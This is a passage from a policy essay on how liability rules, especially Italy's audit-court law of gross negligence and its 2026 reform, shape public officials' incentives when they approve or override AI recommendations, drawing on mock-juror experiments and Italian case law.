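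Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both situations, though much less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the false-alarm rate well, because ignoring a warning looks much less careless if half of the warnings are false. It explains the effect of the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI look reliable. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if even a reliable system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

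Disclosure barely changed the relative risk of disagreeing with the AI. In the brain bleed case, it cut the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about a third, whether the AI had missed the bleed or found it. A radiologist who wanted to avoid blame would therefore still have preferred to make the same mistake as the AI. The experiment didn't include an AI that often missed things. If a grants agency had told its staff that 5% of "eligible" marks were wrong, that figure might count against an officer who signed without looking.

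### A first reading without the AI

In a later study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, 2026), Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave 282 participants a similar case to read. The AI correctly flagged a scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient then received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. Half read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

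Among participants told that the radiologist did a single reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told of two readings. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI. An independent first reading therefore seems to remove most or all of the added blame for contradicting a correct AI.

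We can't tell which part of the procedure persuaded the jurors. They may have valued the independent first opinion or just thought that looking twice is more careful. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would have distinguished these explanations. The double reading protected the radiologist from blame but didn't help the patient, because the radiologist was wrong both times.

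A grants agency could copy this by hiding the system's mark until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. An officer who later overrides the system would then have evidence of having thought about the case, and the agency would learn what its officers would have decided alone. It would also add reading time to every file. If officers recorded "eligible" each time without reading, the record would protect them even though they hadn't considered the case.

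### How much protection following the AI gives

The judge in the drunk-driving case was blamed about as much for following wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice, but the radiologist was blamed much less when the AI was wrong too. One reason may be that a bleed is already on the scan when the radiologist looks at it, so an AI that finds it shows that it could be found. A judge can't find a future crash in a case file, even if an algorithm recommends prison. People may also think that assessing a defendant is the judge's job, and one of Ozer and colleagues' respondents wrote that judges "hold the office".

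Grants work is more like radiology in this respect. If an officer ignored a warning, it would show that the officer could have avoided the mistake. A wrong "eligible" mark would be a weak excuse, as it was for the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Officers therefore have more reason to follow warnings than to trust "eligible" marks.

McLaughlin and Spiess's formula gives a rough estimate of this pressure. In the brain bleed case, contradicting a correct AI made an adverse verdict about 1.3 times as likely as having no AI (72.9/56.3). An officer who otherwise minds both kinds of mistake equally would then need to be about 56% sure, rather than 50%, that a firm was eligible before approving it against a warning. This mild pressure would change decisions only in close cases. It would be stronger if officers overestimated the penalty, which is quite possible. Ozer and colleagues mention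 a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that going against an AI's judgment that a student might be suicidal was unlikely because of the potential liability.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird describes the same incentive in radiology and says that it leads to extra scans and worry for patients. At the grants agency, it would harm eligible firms that the system wrongly flags.

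### From mock jurors to audit courts

A court that orders repayment also has to decide who bears the loss, and it can't charge any of it to the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to divide fault for an accident between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

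One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company. Much of this came from scaling up everyone's share in proportion. After adjusting for that, the figure is 27%.

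In an agency, the officer is the user and the agency is the deployer. Taking the AI off the list of parties to blame could therefore increase the amount the officer owes, even if nobody thinks worse of the officer. But the scenarios involved events like a voice-cloning scam and deleted business data, and none involved an official approving a recommendation.

Unlike any of these mock jurors, the judges in European audit courts are professionals who work from a written file, which may include a log of the documents an officer opened. Mock jurors read a short story, usually once, and answer without hearing lawyers or discussing the case. Professional judges may be better at separating the quality of a decision from its result, but hindsight can still bias them. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises research by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, who found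 that knowing the outcome biased judges' assessments of negligence. An AI's correct warning could increase this bias, because the judge can read a prediction of the loss written before it happened.

People who expect to be judged in hindsight may take too much care. In Bigus and Georgiou's model of financial auditors, neither limiting liability to gross negligence nor capping damages generally solves this problem. If that also holds for officials, a high threshold for liability would reduce their fear less than legislators hope.

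The experiments also asked about ordinary negligence. Participants judged whether a reasonable professional could have acted the same way, or whether a radiologist had used ordinary care and skill. Most of the doctors in the dosage experiments would probably not be liable under a gross negligence standard, because their average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every version except one. A small penalty for rejecting AI advice might then never matter. But it could matter more in some cases, because ignoring an explicit warning can turn an ordinary mistake into an inexcusable one.

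No one in these scenarios clearly rubber-stamped the AI's advice. The radiologists looked at the scans, and the doctors reviewed the patient's file before choosing a dose. The closest evidence on rubber-stamping is that respondents blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had relied too little on his or her own judgment, but this effect was tiny. An experiment could easily add a version in which the official approves the AI's recommendation after four seconds, and ask experienced audit judges whether this is gross negligence.

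## Italy's gross negligence rule from 1996 to 2026

The statute partly determines whether an Italian audit judge would treat a four-second approval as gross negligence. The general rule of 1996 made officials liable for intent or gross negligence but didn't define gross negligence. Parliament didn't add a general definition until January 2026. For more than five years before that, officials were liable for harmful actions only if they had intended the harm.

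### The 1996 threshold

A royal decree of 1923 required Italian state employees to repay losses they caused, even through ordinary negligence. In October 1996 the government raised the liability threshold to gross negligence by emergency decree, and Parliament confirmed the change in December. The same rule barred the Corte dei conti, Italy's audit court, from reviewing the merits of discretionary choices.

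*Sentenza 132/2024* (2024), from Italy's Constitutional Court, explains the reason for the change. Before the reforms of the 1990s, officials applied the law one act at a time. The reforms required them to reach policy goals by a deadline and choose the means themselves. People who make more choices make more mistakes, and lawmakers feared that officials who had to pay for every mistake would stop making decisions.

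The Constitutional Court upheld the new threshold in judgment 371/1998. It reasoned that public work carries a risk of loss, which a liability rule divides between the administration and the employee. The risk should be divided so that the prospect of liability motivates officials rather than deterring them from acting. Parliament may decide how to divide it, unless its choice is manifestly unreasonable or arbitrary.

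This is a good argument for sharing the cost of honest mistakes, since the agency benefits from having thousands of applications decided, but it is much weaker when the officer never opens the files.

### A shield for people who acted

In July 2020, during the pandemic, the government went further and introduced the liability shield. Officials now had to repay a loss caused by their actions only if they had intended the loss, but they remained liable for gross negligence in cases of omission or inaction. The aim was to make inaction riskier for officials than action.

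The government meant the shield to end on 31 July 2021, but successive laws moved the date to the end of 2021, then to June 2023, June 2024 and December 2024. According to imgpress' *Scudo erariale e riforma della Corte dei Conti* (2026), a final extension kept it in force until 31 December 2025.

An official who signs without checking has acted by signing and failed to act by not checking, so the shield's effect depended on which of these counted. Audit judges looked at what physically happened and treated a signature as an action. They pointed out that negligence always involves failing to take some precaution, so if that failure were enough to turn an action into an omission, the shield would have protected almost no careless actions. The Constitutional Court accepted this reading in a case about officers who had co-signed cheques on trust.

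For almost five and a half years, a grants officer who approved an ineligible firm without reading the file was liable only if they had intended the loss. A colleague who failed to act on the application could still be liable for gross negligence. The shield therefore gave officials an incentive to approve applications but not to read the files first.

### What the Constitutional Court decided in 2024

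The audit court's Campania section asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the shield. It argued that officials who know they won't have to pay have less reason to follow even minimal rules of care, and that taxpayers pay for inexcusable mistakes as a result. The government's lawyers replied that fear of legal proceedings had made the administration rigid.

In judgment 132/2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the shield, but only because it was temporary. The judges started from the risk-sharing argument of 1998 and added that the right division of risk can change with circumstances. They used the English terms "overdeterrence" for the danger that officials avoid decisions and "underdeterrence" for the danger that they become careless. No rule can exclude both dangers, so Parliament has to choose which one to accept.

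The judges gave several reasons why officials' work had become harder since the 1990s. European, national, regional and local rules overlap and often conflict. Parliament passes vague laws that leave difficult compromises to the administration. Budget cuts have left offices short of staff and equipment. These conditions make even serious errors more likely, and officials respond by making defensive decisions. The judges thought the vagueness of the term "gross negligence" made officials more defensive, because they can't know in advance how a court will apply it.

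They took defensive decisions as a known fact, however, and cited no measurements of how common they were.

The judges found that two exceptional situations justified the shield. First, Italy had to restart its economy after the pandemic closures. Then it had to carry out its recovery plan, which brought 194.4 billion euros of EU money in instalments that depended on meeting deadlines. Permanently limiting liability to intent would be unconstitutional, because the public would bear nearly all the risk and nothing would discourage gross negligence. Parliament could still limit liability this way for a small number of officials or for activities with an unusually high risk of loss.

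In its judgment, the Court also made suggestions for a permanent reform. A bill by Tommaso Foti, of the governing party Brothers of Italy, had been before Parliament since December 2023, and *Lo ‘scudo erariale’ dinanzi alla Corte costituzionale* (Mercati, 2025) compared it with the Court's suggestions. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 27 December 2025, four days before the shield expired. The table compares the suggestions with the text of Law 1 of 7 January 2026 (*Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026).

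| Constitutional Court's suggestion | Law 1/2026 |
|---|---|
| Define gross negligence by listing types of conduct | Four types of conduct and an exclusion |
| Cap what an official pays, perhaps with payment in instalments | A double cap, but no instalments |
| Make some reductions compulsory for the judge | The cap is a compulsory reduction |
| Strengthen the audit court's controls and protect officials who follow its guidance | Wider controls and opinions, with protection even if the court stays silent |
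| Encourage insurance | Compulsory insurance |
| Limit liability to intent for particular officials or acts | Intent only, for court settlements and tax settlements |
| Stop liabilities from piling up over the same facts | Nothing direct, and a new fine for delays |

### The 2026 definition

Law 1/2026 keeps the threshold of 1996 and lists the kinds of conduct that count as gross negligence. The examples below are invented.

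| Element | Example at a grants agency |
|---|---|
| Manifest breach of the applicable law | The officer knows that a firm has 80 employees and approves it although the rules set the limit at 50 |
| Misrepresentation of fact (*travisamento del fatto*) | The officer treats a letter refusing the firm a tax certificate as if it were the certificate |
| Asserting a fact that the file indisputably excludes | The decision states that the firm is trading, but the file contains the court order that closed it |
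| Denying a fact that the file indisputably proves | The decision states that the firm has no tax debt, but the file contains its signed admission of one |

To decide whether a breach is manifest, judges consider in particular how clear and precise the rule was, and how inexcusable and serious the failure to follow it was. For example, a limit of 50 employees is clear, but a rule on counting seasonal workers across linked companies may not be, so an officer who misapplies the counting rule has a better defence.

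The clarity of the rule is a useful test because an official can judge it before signing. The other factors help less because "serious" and "inexcusable" only restate the usual meaning of gross negligence.

The word "indisputably" is also open to interpretation. In the original grants example, the application form listed 45 employees and the annual accounts listed 80. A prosecutor would say the accounts prove the figure was 80, while the officer's lawyer would say a file containing both figures doesn't indisputably prove either.

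Officials are not grossly negligent if they broke a rule or failed to act because they relied on prevailing case law or on the opinion of a competent authority. For example, an officer who follows a ministry's mistaken guidance on seasonal workers is not grossly negligent. An AI recommendation does not clearly count as either kind of source.

None of the four elements mentions failing to check. The 2023 public contracts code has a different definition for officials who buy goods and services. Under its Article 2(3), gross negligence includes breaking legal rules or limits that the administration has set for itself, and plainly breaching the rules of prudence, skill and diligence. It also includes omitting the precautions, checks and prior inquiries that administrative work normally requires, to the extent that they could be expected of that official in that case. The code has the same exclusion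 for case law and official opinions.

An official who skips a normal check on a supplier therefore meets the code's definition of gross negligence, but one who skips the same check on a grant applicant meets the general definition only if a clear rule required the check or the decision contradicts the file. The decision may not contradict the file if the missing information was in a register that nobody consulted. The speech in the Corte dei conti's *Inaugurazione anno giudiziario 2026* (2026) noted that the two definitions are hard to reconcile.

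In August 2026 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, first commented on the general definition. NT+ Diritto's *Danno erariale, primo chiarimento delle Sezioni Unite sulla “legge Foti”* reports its order 24765/2026, in a case about the chairman of a publicly owned company that had failed to collect municipal taxes. The judges wrote that the definition adds no limit to liability and only specifies what is and isn't gross negligence. If so, a serious failure to check that counted as gross negligence before 2026 should still count. But the judges didn't need this point to decide the case, because they can review only whether the audit court had jurisdiction. They left the audit court to apply the definition.

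### What an official can still owe

Unless the official acted with intent or made an illicit gain, Law 1/2026 limits repayment to the lower of two amounts:

maximum repayment = the lower of (0.3 × loss) and (2 × annual gross pay)

The pay used is that of the year in which the harmful conduct began, or of the year just before or after. Suppose the grants officer earns 32,000 euros a year. If the loss is 100,000 euros, the officer owes at most 30,000. If the loss is a million, 30% would be 300,000 euros, so the limit of twice annual pay applies and the officer owes at most 64,000. This maximum stops growing once the loss exceeds about 213,000 euros, so the officer has no more money at stake on a file worth ten million euros than on one worth 250,000, although the agency would want the larger file read much more carefully.

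Audit judges already had discretion to reduce what an official owed. They must now also consider whether the administration contributed to the loss. If an agency gave its officers sixty files a day and a faulty system, the judges could count that against its claim.

Anyone taking a post that involves managing public resources and falls under the audit court's jurisdiction must first buy insurance against losses caused by gross negligence. The insurer must be a party to any trial over the loss. As in the earlier grants example, this insurance can weaken the official's financial incentive to check.

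In more serious cases, judges may suspend a convicted official from managing public resources for six months to three years, during which the official does study and research work. Insurance doesn't protect against suspension in the same way as it does against the debt, so an insured official may worry more about being suspended. However, voluntary payment of everything due under the final judgment ends all other effects of the conviction, including, if the rule is read literally, the suspension.

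A time limit also protects officials. The state's claim expires five years after the harmful event, regardless of when the administration finds out about it, unless someone deliberately concealed the loss. An agency that discovers in the sixth year that its system had been misreading staff numbers can't recover the early payments from the officers who approved them.

The law treats delay more severely. Officials responsible for recovery-plan procedures face a fine if, through their own fault, a procedure overruns its deadline by more than 10%. The fine ranges from 150 euros to two years' gross pay, and this maximum is about the same as the cap on damages for gross negligence. An officer who is behind schedule on such a programme could reasonably conclude that it is safest to approve the next file quickly.

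The definition, the caps and the other changes to liability also apply to past conduct in all cases without a final judgment when the law took effect. This can't change how boldly or carefully officials made their decisions, only what they owe. The arguments about deterrence and fear therefore don't justify this part of the law, though fairness between defendants might.

### Opinions and silence

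An administration can also obtain protection in advance. Some acts, including large public contracts, go to the audit court for a legality check before they take effect. If the court registers an act, the official is not grossly negligent over any loss the act causes. This protection used to cover only the points the court had examined. Law 1/2026 removed that limit and extended the protection to attached documents on which the act depends. De Leonardis (2026) calls the protection a shielding effect in *L’effetto “scudante” dell’esito favorevole del controllo preventivo di legittimità*.

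If the court misses its deadline, the act counts as registered, and the official has the same protection as if the judges had approved it.

Ministries, regions and municipalities can also ask the audit court for an opinion on public accounting. They can raise legal questions about specific recovery-plan cases worth at least a million euros, provided the act isn't subject to the prior check and prosecutors haven't notified anyone of a possible claim. Officials who follow the opinion are not grossly negligent. If the court doesn't answer within 30 days, its silence counts as agreement with the solution the administration proposed, or as a no if the administration proposed none.

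An opinion from the court could be very useful to an official facing a vague rule, because somebody competent has considered the problem. But the official gets the same protection if the court doesn't reply, even though perhaps nobody has considered it. This gives the official a reason to put a convenient answer in the request, and that answer is safer when the court is overworked and less likely to reply. Unlike the shield, this protection at least requires the administration to state the legal question before acting.

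The law now also presumes that elected politicians acted in good faith, unless somebody proves otherwise, when they adopt an act that the responsible technical or administrative officials proposed or signed. The presumption doesn't apply if there was a formal opinion against the act. The official's signature therefore matters more, because the politician can rely on it while the official stays liable for gross negligence.

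### The case for the reform and the case against it

Supporters mainly cite "fear of signing" (*paura della firma*), the worry that an honest decision will lead to a ruinous claim years later. The Constitutional Court warned in 2024 that if Parliament did nothing, this fear would return once the shield expired and slow public work again. Italy's national fire service (Vigili del Fuoco, 2026) presents the new law in its guidance as a return to liability for gross negligence after five years of the shield, with more certainty about what the term means.

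Law 1/2026 made officials' liability for their actions stricter than it was under the shield. That liability is still milder than under the 1996 rule, mainly because of the caps and the protection that results from silence. Supporters and critics can both be right about the direction of change if they start from different years.

The argument from fear supports the law's definition of gross negligence better than its caps on what officials owe. A clear definition can assure careful officials that they are safe without excusing careless ones. This is consistent with Craswell and Calfee's finding that vague standards can cause too much care as well as too little. The caps apply the same rule to an official who made a borderline mistake and one who never opened the file. They may reassure officials more, since a frightened official thinks about losing a house, but they also weaken deterrence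 more.

Audit judges and prosecutors have been the most prominent critics of the reform. In *Relazione del Procuratore regionale Paolo Luigi Rebecchi*, the regional prosecutor Rebecchi (2026) discusses it alongside Italy's duty under EU law to reclaim misused recovery funds. If the firm that received a grant is bankrupt, the public now bears at least 70% of a loss caused by an official's gross negligence.

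Others object more to the audit court's new position than to the threshold. Sucameli, an audit judge, regards officials' fear of signing as rhetoric that hides a change in the relationship between politics and justice (*La riforma della Corte dei conti*, 2026). Rivosecchi (2026) writes that Parliament seems to have crossed constitutional limits in its dealings with the court. Foà, a professor of administrative law in Turin, asks whether the judge is becoming a co-administrator (*La riforma della Corte dei conti e della responsabilità amministrativa. Profili critici*, 2026).

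Foà's question about the system of opinions is serious, because judges who have advised an administration on a specific case have a stake in the advice being right. But the objections about independence don't show that the law affects how carefully officials work. Audit judges also have an interest in keeping their powers, just as officials have an interest in paying less.

### Rulings and decrees up to December 2026

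The new law doesn't cover some kinds of liability. In the Corte dei conti's *Sentenza 30 settembre 2026, n. 159* (2026), appeal judges held that it doesn't apply to the separate penalties for officials who cause a municipality's insolvency. The case came from Pizzone, a small town in Molise. A lower court had imposed penalties of 24,000 and about 4,800 euros. In the Corte dei conti's *Ord. 9/2026* (2026), the same appeals section referred questions from a Liguria case to the Constitutional Court, which doesn't seem to have published a decision on them by early December.

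Law 1/2026 also gave the government twelve months to reorganise the audit court by decree. Feleppa's *Corte dei Conti, i magistrati frenano la riforma* (2026) reports that in early August the audit judges' association asked the government to postpone the decree, citing threats to independence, efficiency and legal safeguards. According to il Giornale's *Corte dei Conti, le toghe sfidano il governo* (2026), the judges were ready to strike over it.

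A draft from September would give the prosecutor general in Rome more control over local prosecutors. According to NT+ Enti Locali & PA's *Corte dei conti, più poteri a Roma e meno presidenti nelle Regioni*, the prosecutor general would have to sign claims of 10 million euros or more against regional presidents and the mayors and executive councillors of main cities. The prosecutor general would also have to sign claims that raise questions without precedent in the audit court's judgments. The first claim against an official for approving a wrong AI recommendation might well raise such a question, and in that case a local prosecutor could not bring it alone.

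The decree has been stalled since November, when centre-left regions opposed it and the government failed to reach the agreement it had sought with the regions. NT+ Enti Locali & PA's *Corte conti, salta l'intesa con le Regioni sulla riforma* reports that the text is going back to the Council of Ministers. The government's power to issue the decree expires in January 2027, but could be extended by 90 days if Parliament's committees are still examining the draft near the deadline.

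## Italian audit-court cases on officials who signed without checking

No Italian court seems to have ruled yet on an official who approved a wrong AI recommendation. But audit judges have had to decide how much officials should check before signing things that other people prepared, such as cheques and subsidy claims. These cases are the closest tested parallel to a grants officer approving an AI recommendation.

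The parallel with reviewing AI recommendations isn't perfect. An officer can ask a colleague what a payment is for, and may have good reason to trust someone after ten years in the same office, although that colleague may be stealing.

### The cashier's cheques

In judgment 132/2024, the Constitutional Court upheld the liability shield in a case that began with a theft from the Carabinieri, Italy's military police. According to the prosecutor, the sergeant who served as cashier of the force's regional command in Campania cashed 78 unauthorised cheques between May 2010 and January 2021 and never paid the money into the command's accounts.

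Every cheque needed two signatures. The prosecutor claimed 2,413,150 euros from the cashier for intentional misconduct and, as a fallback, 2,013,350 euros from five other carabinieri for gross negligence. The five had run the administrative service or its financial section at various times. All had allegedly failed to supervise the accounts, and three had also co-signed cheques on trust.

A genuine cheque started with a payment order, and these had none. A co-signer who asked to see the order would have discovered the problem at once, which is probably why the Campania judges called the failure to verify glaring. The theft was harder for supervisors to detect, because cheques without payment orders left no trace in the books, and the cashier got past the daily, monthly and special checks. The co-signers were therefore best placed to stop the theft.

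The unauthorised cheques appeared about once every seven weeks on average, presumably among many genuine ones. An officer who signed without looking would have been right most of the time, as would a grants officer who approved every recommendation from a system that rarely makes mistakes.

All but nine of the cheques date from before the shield, when a grossly negligent co-signer was liable with no statutory cap. If the prosecutor's account is right, the co-signers still went ten years without asking for a payment order. The case shows that people can ignore a large risk if nothing reminds them of it, but one office isn't enough evidence to conclude that liability never works.

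### Why a signature counted as an action

The co-signers signed nine of the cheques after 17 July 2020, when the shield took effect. Whether it protected them for these nine depended on whether signing without looking counted as an action or an omission.

The Campania judges treated the co-signing as an action because the co-signers had physically signed. Audit judges in Emilia-Romagna (judgment 72/2022), Sicily (305/2023), Trentino-Alto Adige (19/2023) and Sardinia (32/2024) had used the same physical test. The Constitutional Court only had to check that this reasoning wasn't plainly wrong, but it added that co-signing a cheque is undoubtedly an action in the physical sense.

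One of the five, whom the judgment calls V.L., had co-signed cheques, while another, S.R., had only failed to check them. Because of the shield, V.L. owed nothing for signing the last nine cheques, but S.R. could still owe money for not checking them. The Campania judges considered this unreasonable discrimination. The Constitutional Court replied that supervisors can also either act or fail to act, and that the shield covered their actions too. On that logic, a supervisor who approved the cashier's accounts without reading them would have had more protection than one who neither read nor approved them.

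The Constitutional Court left it to the Campania section to decide who owed what, which meant the section could still hold the co-signers liable for the earlier cheques.

The same test would apply to AI recommendations that officials approved before 2026. Suppose one agency pays a grant only when an officer clicks approve, while another pays automatically unless an officer objects within two days. Officers at both agencies ignore the file. The officer who clicked has acted and is liable only for intent, but the one who let the two days pass has failed to act and can be liable for gross negligence. Liability would therefore depend on a choice that a software designer made for convenience. Because claims expire five years after the loss, such cases could reach the courts until the end of 2030. For conduct since January 2026, the threshold is gross negligence whether the officer acted or failed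 to act.

### Validating claims in a farm subsidy system

Two Sicilian appeal judgments from 2025 concerned officials who signed by clicking in a computer system. Lupi, Cerioni and colleagues (2026) summarise both in the audit-court prosecutors' annual review, *Cerimonia di inaugurazione dell'anno giudiziario 2026*.

Italian farmers usually apply for EU subsidies through assistance centres. The centre's staff enter the farmer's data in a national system called SIAN and validate the claim with their personal login. Before they do so, they must check that the farmer has a document, such as a deed or lease, giving a right to use the land. The national paying agency, AGEA, does further checks later.

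In judgment 38/A/2025, the judges held that staff who had validated claims without effective checks had committed a serious breach of duty. They held that failing to obtain or keep the farm's paper file is also a serious breach. AGEA's later checks didn't excuse the staff, because the centre had the primary duty to verify. In judgment 48/A/2025, which concerned a centre's director, the judges treated it as gross negligence to validate a claim if no land document existed when it was submitted. Other people's fraud didn't excuse the director, and the judges ruled out any reduction of the debt.

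An officer who approves an AI recommendation could try the same defences, arguing that the agency audits payments later or that the firm lied. Neither defence would help much if the officer had skipped a required check that would have exposed the lie.

The first judgment went further and held that staff act with intent (*dolo eventuale*) if they accept the risk that the farmer's statements are false and either validate claims without the required documents or let others use their login to do so. Under this reading, the staff member and the farmer are jointly liable for the whole loss, and the 2026 cap doesn't apply because it excludes intentional conduct.

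This reasoning is harder to apply to a grants officer who knows that the system errs in 5% of files and approves them all unread. That officer also accepts a risk, but relying on a system that is usually right is less serious than validating a claim with the key document missing. The statute also requires proof that the official wanted the harmful event to happen, so the officer would have a strong counterargument.

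### Whose job the check was

Defendants who relied on others have also won. In judgment 114/2025, the audit court's first central appeal section overturned an order for a farming company and its legal representative to repay EU subsidies. (The court can also hear cases against private recipients of public funds.) Intermediary firms had organised the grazing that the subsidy required, and an assistance centre had submitted the claim. According to Lupi and colleagues, the judges found neither intent nor gross negligence, because the centre had a duty to check all the requirements first.

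The farming company was excused for relying on the centre, but the Sicilian centres were not excused for relying on AGEA's later checks, because in both situations the centre had the duty to verify first. A grants officer whose job is to check eligibility is in the centre's position, however good the AI is. If the agency's procedures gave the staff-number check to another unit, an officer who relied on that unit's result would be more like the farming company.

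Elected politicians have a broader excuse than officials. Even before the 2026 reform, they were not liable if they approved in good faith an act that was the responsibility of the technical or administrative offices. Officials in those offices had no equally general right to rely on each other.

Blame can also shift from officials to an applicant who skilfully deceives them. In judgment 42/2025 from Molise, a company had obtained public financing with false accounts that misled the officials examining its application. The judges ordered the company and its representative to repay the money. In a grants case, the equivalent would be a forged payroll that passed every check the officer was supposed to make. The Sicilian director couldn't use this argument because the land document was missing.

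In judgment 129/2025, the third central appeal section found the statutory auditors of a publicly owned company, whose job was to check, grossly negligent. It held that auditors must supervise effectively and not just act as notaries for the board's decisions. If a decision is plainly unlawful, they must use their powers, for example by demanding information or challenging the decision in court.

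It was enough for the judges that the auditors' inaction let the harmful conduct continue, and they didn't require proof that action would certainly have prevented the loss. An officer who rubber-stamps a file without opening it will often say that reading it would have changed nothing. That defence would be weaker if judges extended the auditors' rule to such officers. But the extension would also create the risk described in Craswell and Calfee's model, in which people take too much care when they are held liable for losses that proper care might not have prevented.

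Working conditions can count in the signer's favour. In order 9/2026, the Corte dei conti's second central appeal section explains that judges now consider the organisation, the circumstances and the individual when asking whether an official could have foreseen and prevented the loss, instead of comparing every official with one ideal careful person. Judges can also reduce the sum owed because of complicated rules, inexperience or a badly disorganised office. A grants officer with sixty files a day could therefore cite the workload both to deny that the negligence was gross and to ask for a smaller debt.

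### A failure to check under the 2026 definition

The closest example so far of judges applying Law 1/2026 to a failure to check comes from a hospital in Genoa. In 2014 a doctor there performed a lumbar puncture on a patient taking anticoagulants, even though the drugs ruled out the procedure. The patient was left unable to walk. The health authority paid a settlement of 1.35 million euros, including 100,000 euros for the patient's lawyers.

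In judgment 103/2024, the Liguria section ordered the doctor to repay 945,000 euros and a colleague 135,000. A third doctor had already settled for 90,000. The first doctor appealed and, once the new law was in force, argued that the negligence didn't meet the law's definition of gross negligence.

The prosecutors answered that "applicable law" in the definition includes professional guidelines, so a doctor who ignores a clear guideline can commit a manifest breach. They also argued that the doctor had misrepresented the facts by wrongly assuming that the conditions for the procedure were met. In April 2026 the appeal judges rejected the doctor's objections in judgment 74/2026. They later wrote in their order that the new definition of gross negligence can be read consistently with established case law.

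The definition of gross negligence doesn't mention failing to check, but both of the prosecutors' arguments would be useful against an official who approved an AI recommendation unread. If guidelines count as law, a grants officer who skips a comparison on the agency's checklist may have committed a manifest breach. If an unchecked assumption counts as misrepresenting a fact, an officer who believes a firm has 45 employees because the system reported that number may have misrepresented a fact. Neither argument is settled law for office work. The hospital case is also easier to prove, because the guideline was specific and the danger to the patient was well known.

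The doctor may still pay much less under the new cap. Thirty percent of the loss is 405,000 euros, and the doctor says that twice the 2014 salary would be only 170,000. The appeal judges have asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the cap. They consider it irrational, partly because the law makes a reduction compulsory but also keeps their old discretion to reduce a debt, and doesn't specify how the two fit together.

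### How few reports become claims

Italy's regional prosecutors received 48,505 reports of possible losses in 2025, up from 36,909 the year before. They closed 43,255 cases in 2025, some from earlier years, dropping 20,184 without an investigation and 23,071 after one.

A prosecutor has to close a case if the official wasn't at least grossly negligent, or if the shield applied and the official didn't act with intent. Lupi and colleagues don't say how many cases were closed for these reasons. They mention one case, in Bolzano, that was closed because the official had followed an opinion from the audit court itself. That excuse therefore hardly ever decided a case before Law 1/2026 extended it.

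The table shows what happens to the reports in Lazio, the region around Rome, using figures from Rebecchi (2026), in *Relazione del Procuratore regionale*. Some reports aren't specific or concrete enough to investigate, according to the Corte dei conti's *Relazione del Procuratore regionale lazio* (2025).

| Lazio, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 3,603 |
| New investigations | 934 |
| Formal notices inviting suspects to respond | 95 |
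| Claims brought to court | 81 |
| Total claimed | €37.2 million |
| Recovered after judgments, including older ones | €25.1 million |
| Repaid during investigations | €1.9 million |

There were 81 claims for 3,603 reports, or about 2%. The earlier economic example also used 2%, but as the assumed share of actual losses that the state pursues. The two rates measure different things because many reports involve no loss and many losses are never reported.

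The chance of a claim for careless review is probably much lower than these totals suggest. Twenty of the 81 claims concerned one scheme at a Rome hospital group, where staff had falsified their attendance records. About 26 million of the 37.2 million euros came from four claims against energy companies that had allegedly obtained subsidies for energy savings illegally.

The judgments are just as mixed. Lazio's judges ordered one energy company to pay 4.6 million euros, while 13 judgments about attendance ranged from 500 to about 9,000 euros each. Clear cases of officials merely failing to check are hard to find in the list. One new claim comes close, in which private recipients allegedly diverted 804,188 euros of education funding and the prosecutor also wants the institute's manager and auditor to pay if the recipients don't.

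Rebecchi argues that such figures leave out the mistakes that administrations correct as soon as an investigation starts. For example, a cancer hospital in Rome had added drivers to a contract for security guards without a new tender. After the prosecutor ordered it to hand over documents, the hospital cancelled that part of the contract and recovered the money. Rebecchi fears that the new caps will make such corrections less common. This is plausible, and such corrections are a benefit of enforcement that doesn't require a trial. But the hospital acted only after the prosecutor had started investigating, which is different from an official taking more care before signing.

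### The losses an audit court doesn't see

The Constitutional Court said in 2024 that administrative liability requires a loss to public funds and cannot exceed the amount of that loss. An official who makes two equally bad mistakes can therefore be liable for only one of them if the other caused no loss.

| The official's mistake | Who loses money | What appears in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
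| Pays a firm that isn't eligible | The agency | The whole grant |
| Refuses a firm that is eligible | The firm | Usually nothing |
| Fails to collect money that a citizen owes | The agency | The missing revenue |
| Collects money that a citizen doesn't owe | The citizen | A gain, unless the citizen gets it back |

Judgment 66/2025 from Lazio illustrates the first row. The members of a body that managed EU farm funds interpreted the rules too generously, which in effect extended the deadline for granting aid to young farmers. The EU imposed a financial correction, and the judges ordered the members to pay 93,792 euros. If they had instead read the rules too strictly and turned away young farmers who qualified, the EU would have had no payment to correct.

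Some cases also fall in the third row. Rebecchi lists a claim for 548,321 euros over rents that a municipality had failed to collect, and judgment 246/2025 ordered payment of 16,162 euros because someone hadn't reported a loss of farm subsidies before the time limit ran out. The prosecutor's account of the main kinds of loss includes nothing equivalent to a wrongly refused benefit. Courts award damages for poor public service, but they base the amount on wasted wages or the administration's costs of putting things right, not on what the citizen went without.

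Suppose the grants officer has 100 doubtful applications, each with a 20% chance of being ineligible. If the officer approves them all, about 20 ineligible firms receive a total of 2 million euros, which the accounts show as a loss. If the officer refuses them all, about 80 eligible firms miss out on a total of 8 million euros, but the accounts show no loss. An officer who cares only about personal liability would refuse all 100.

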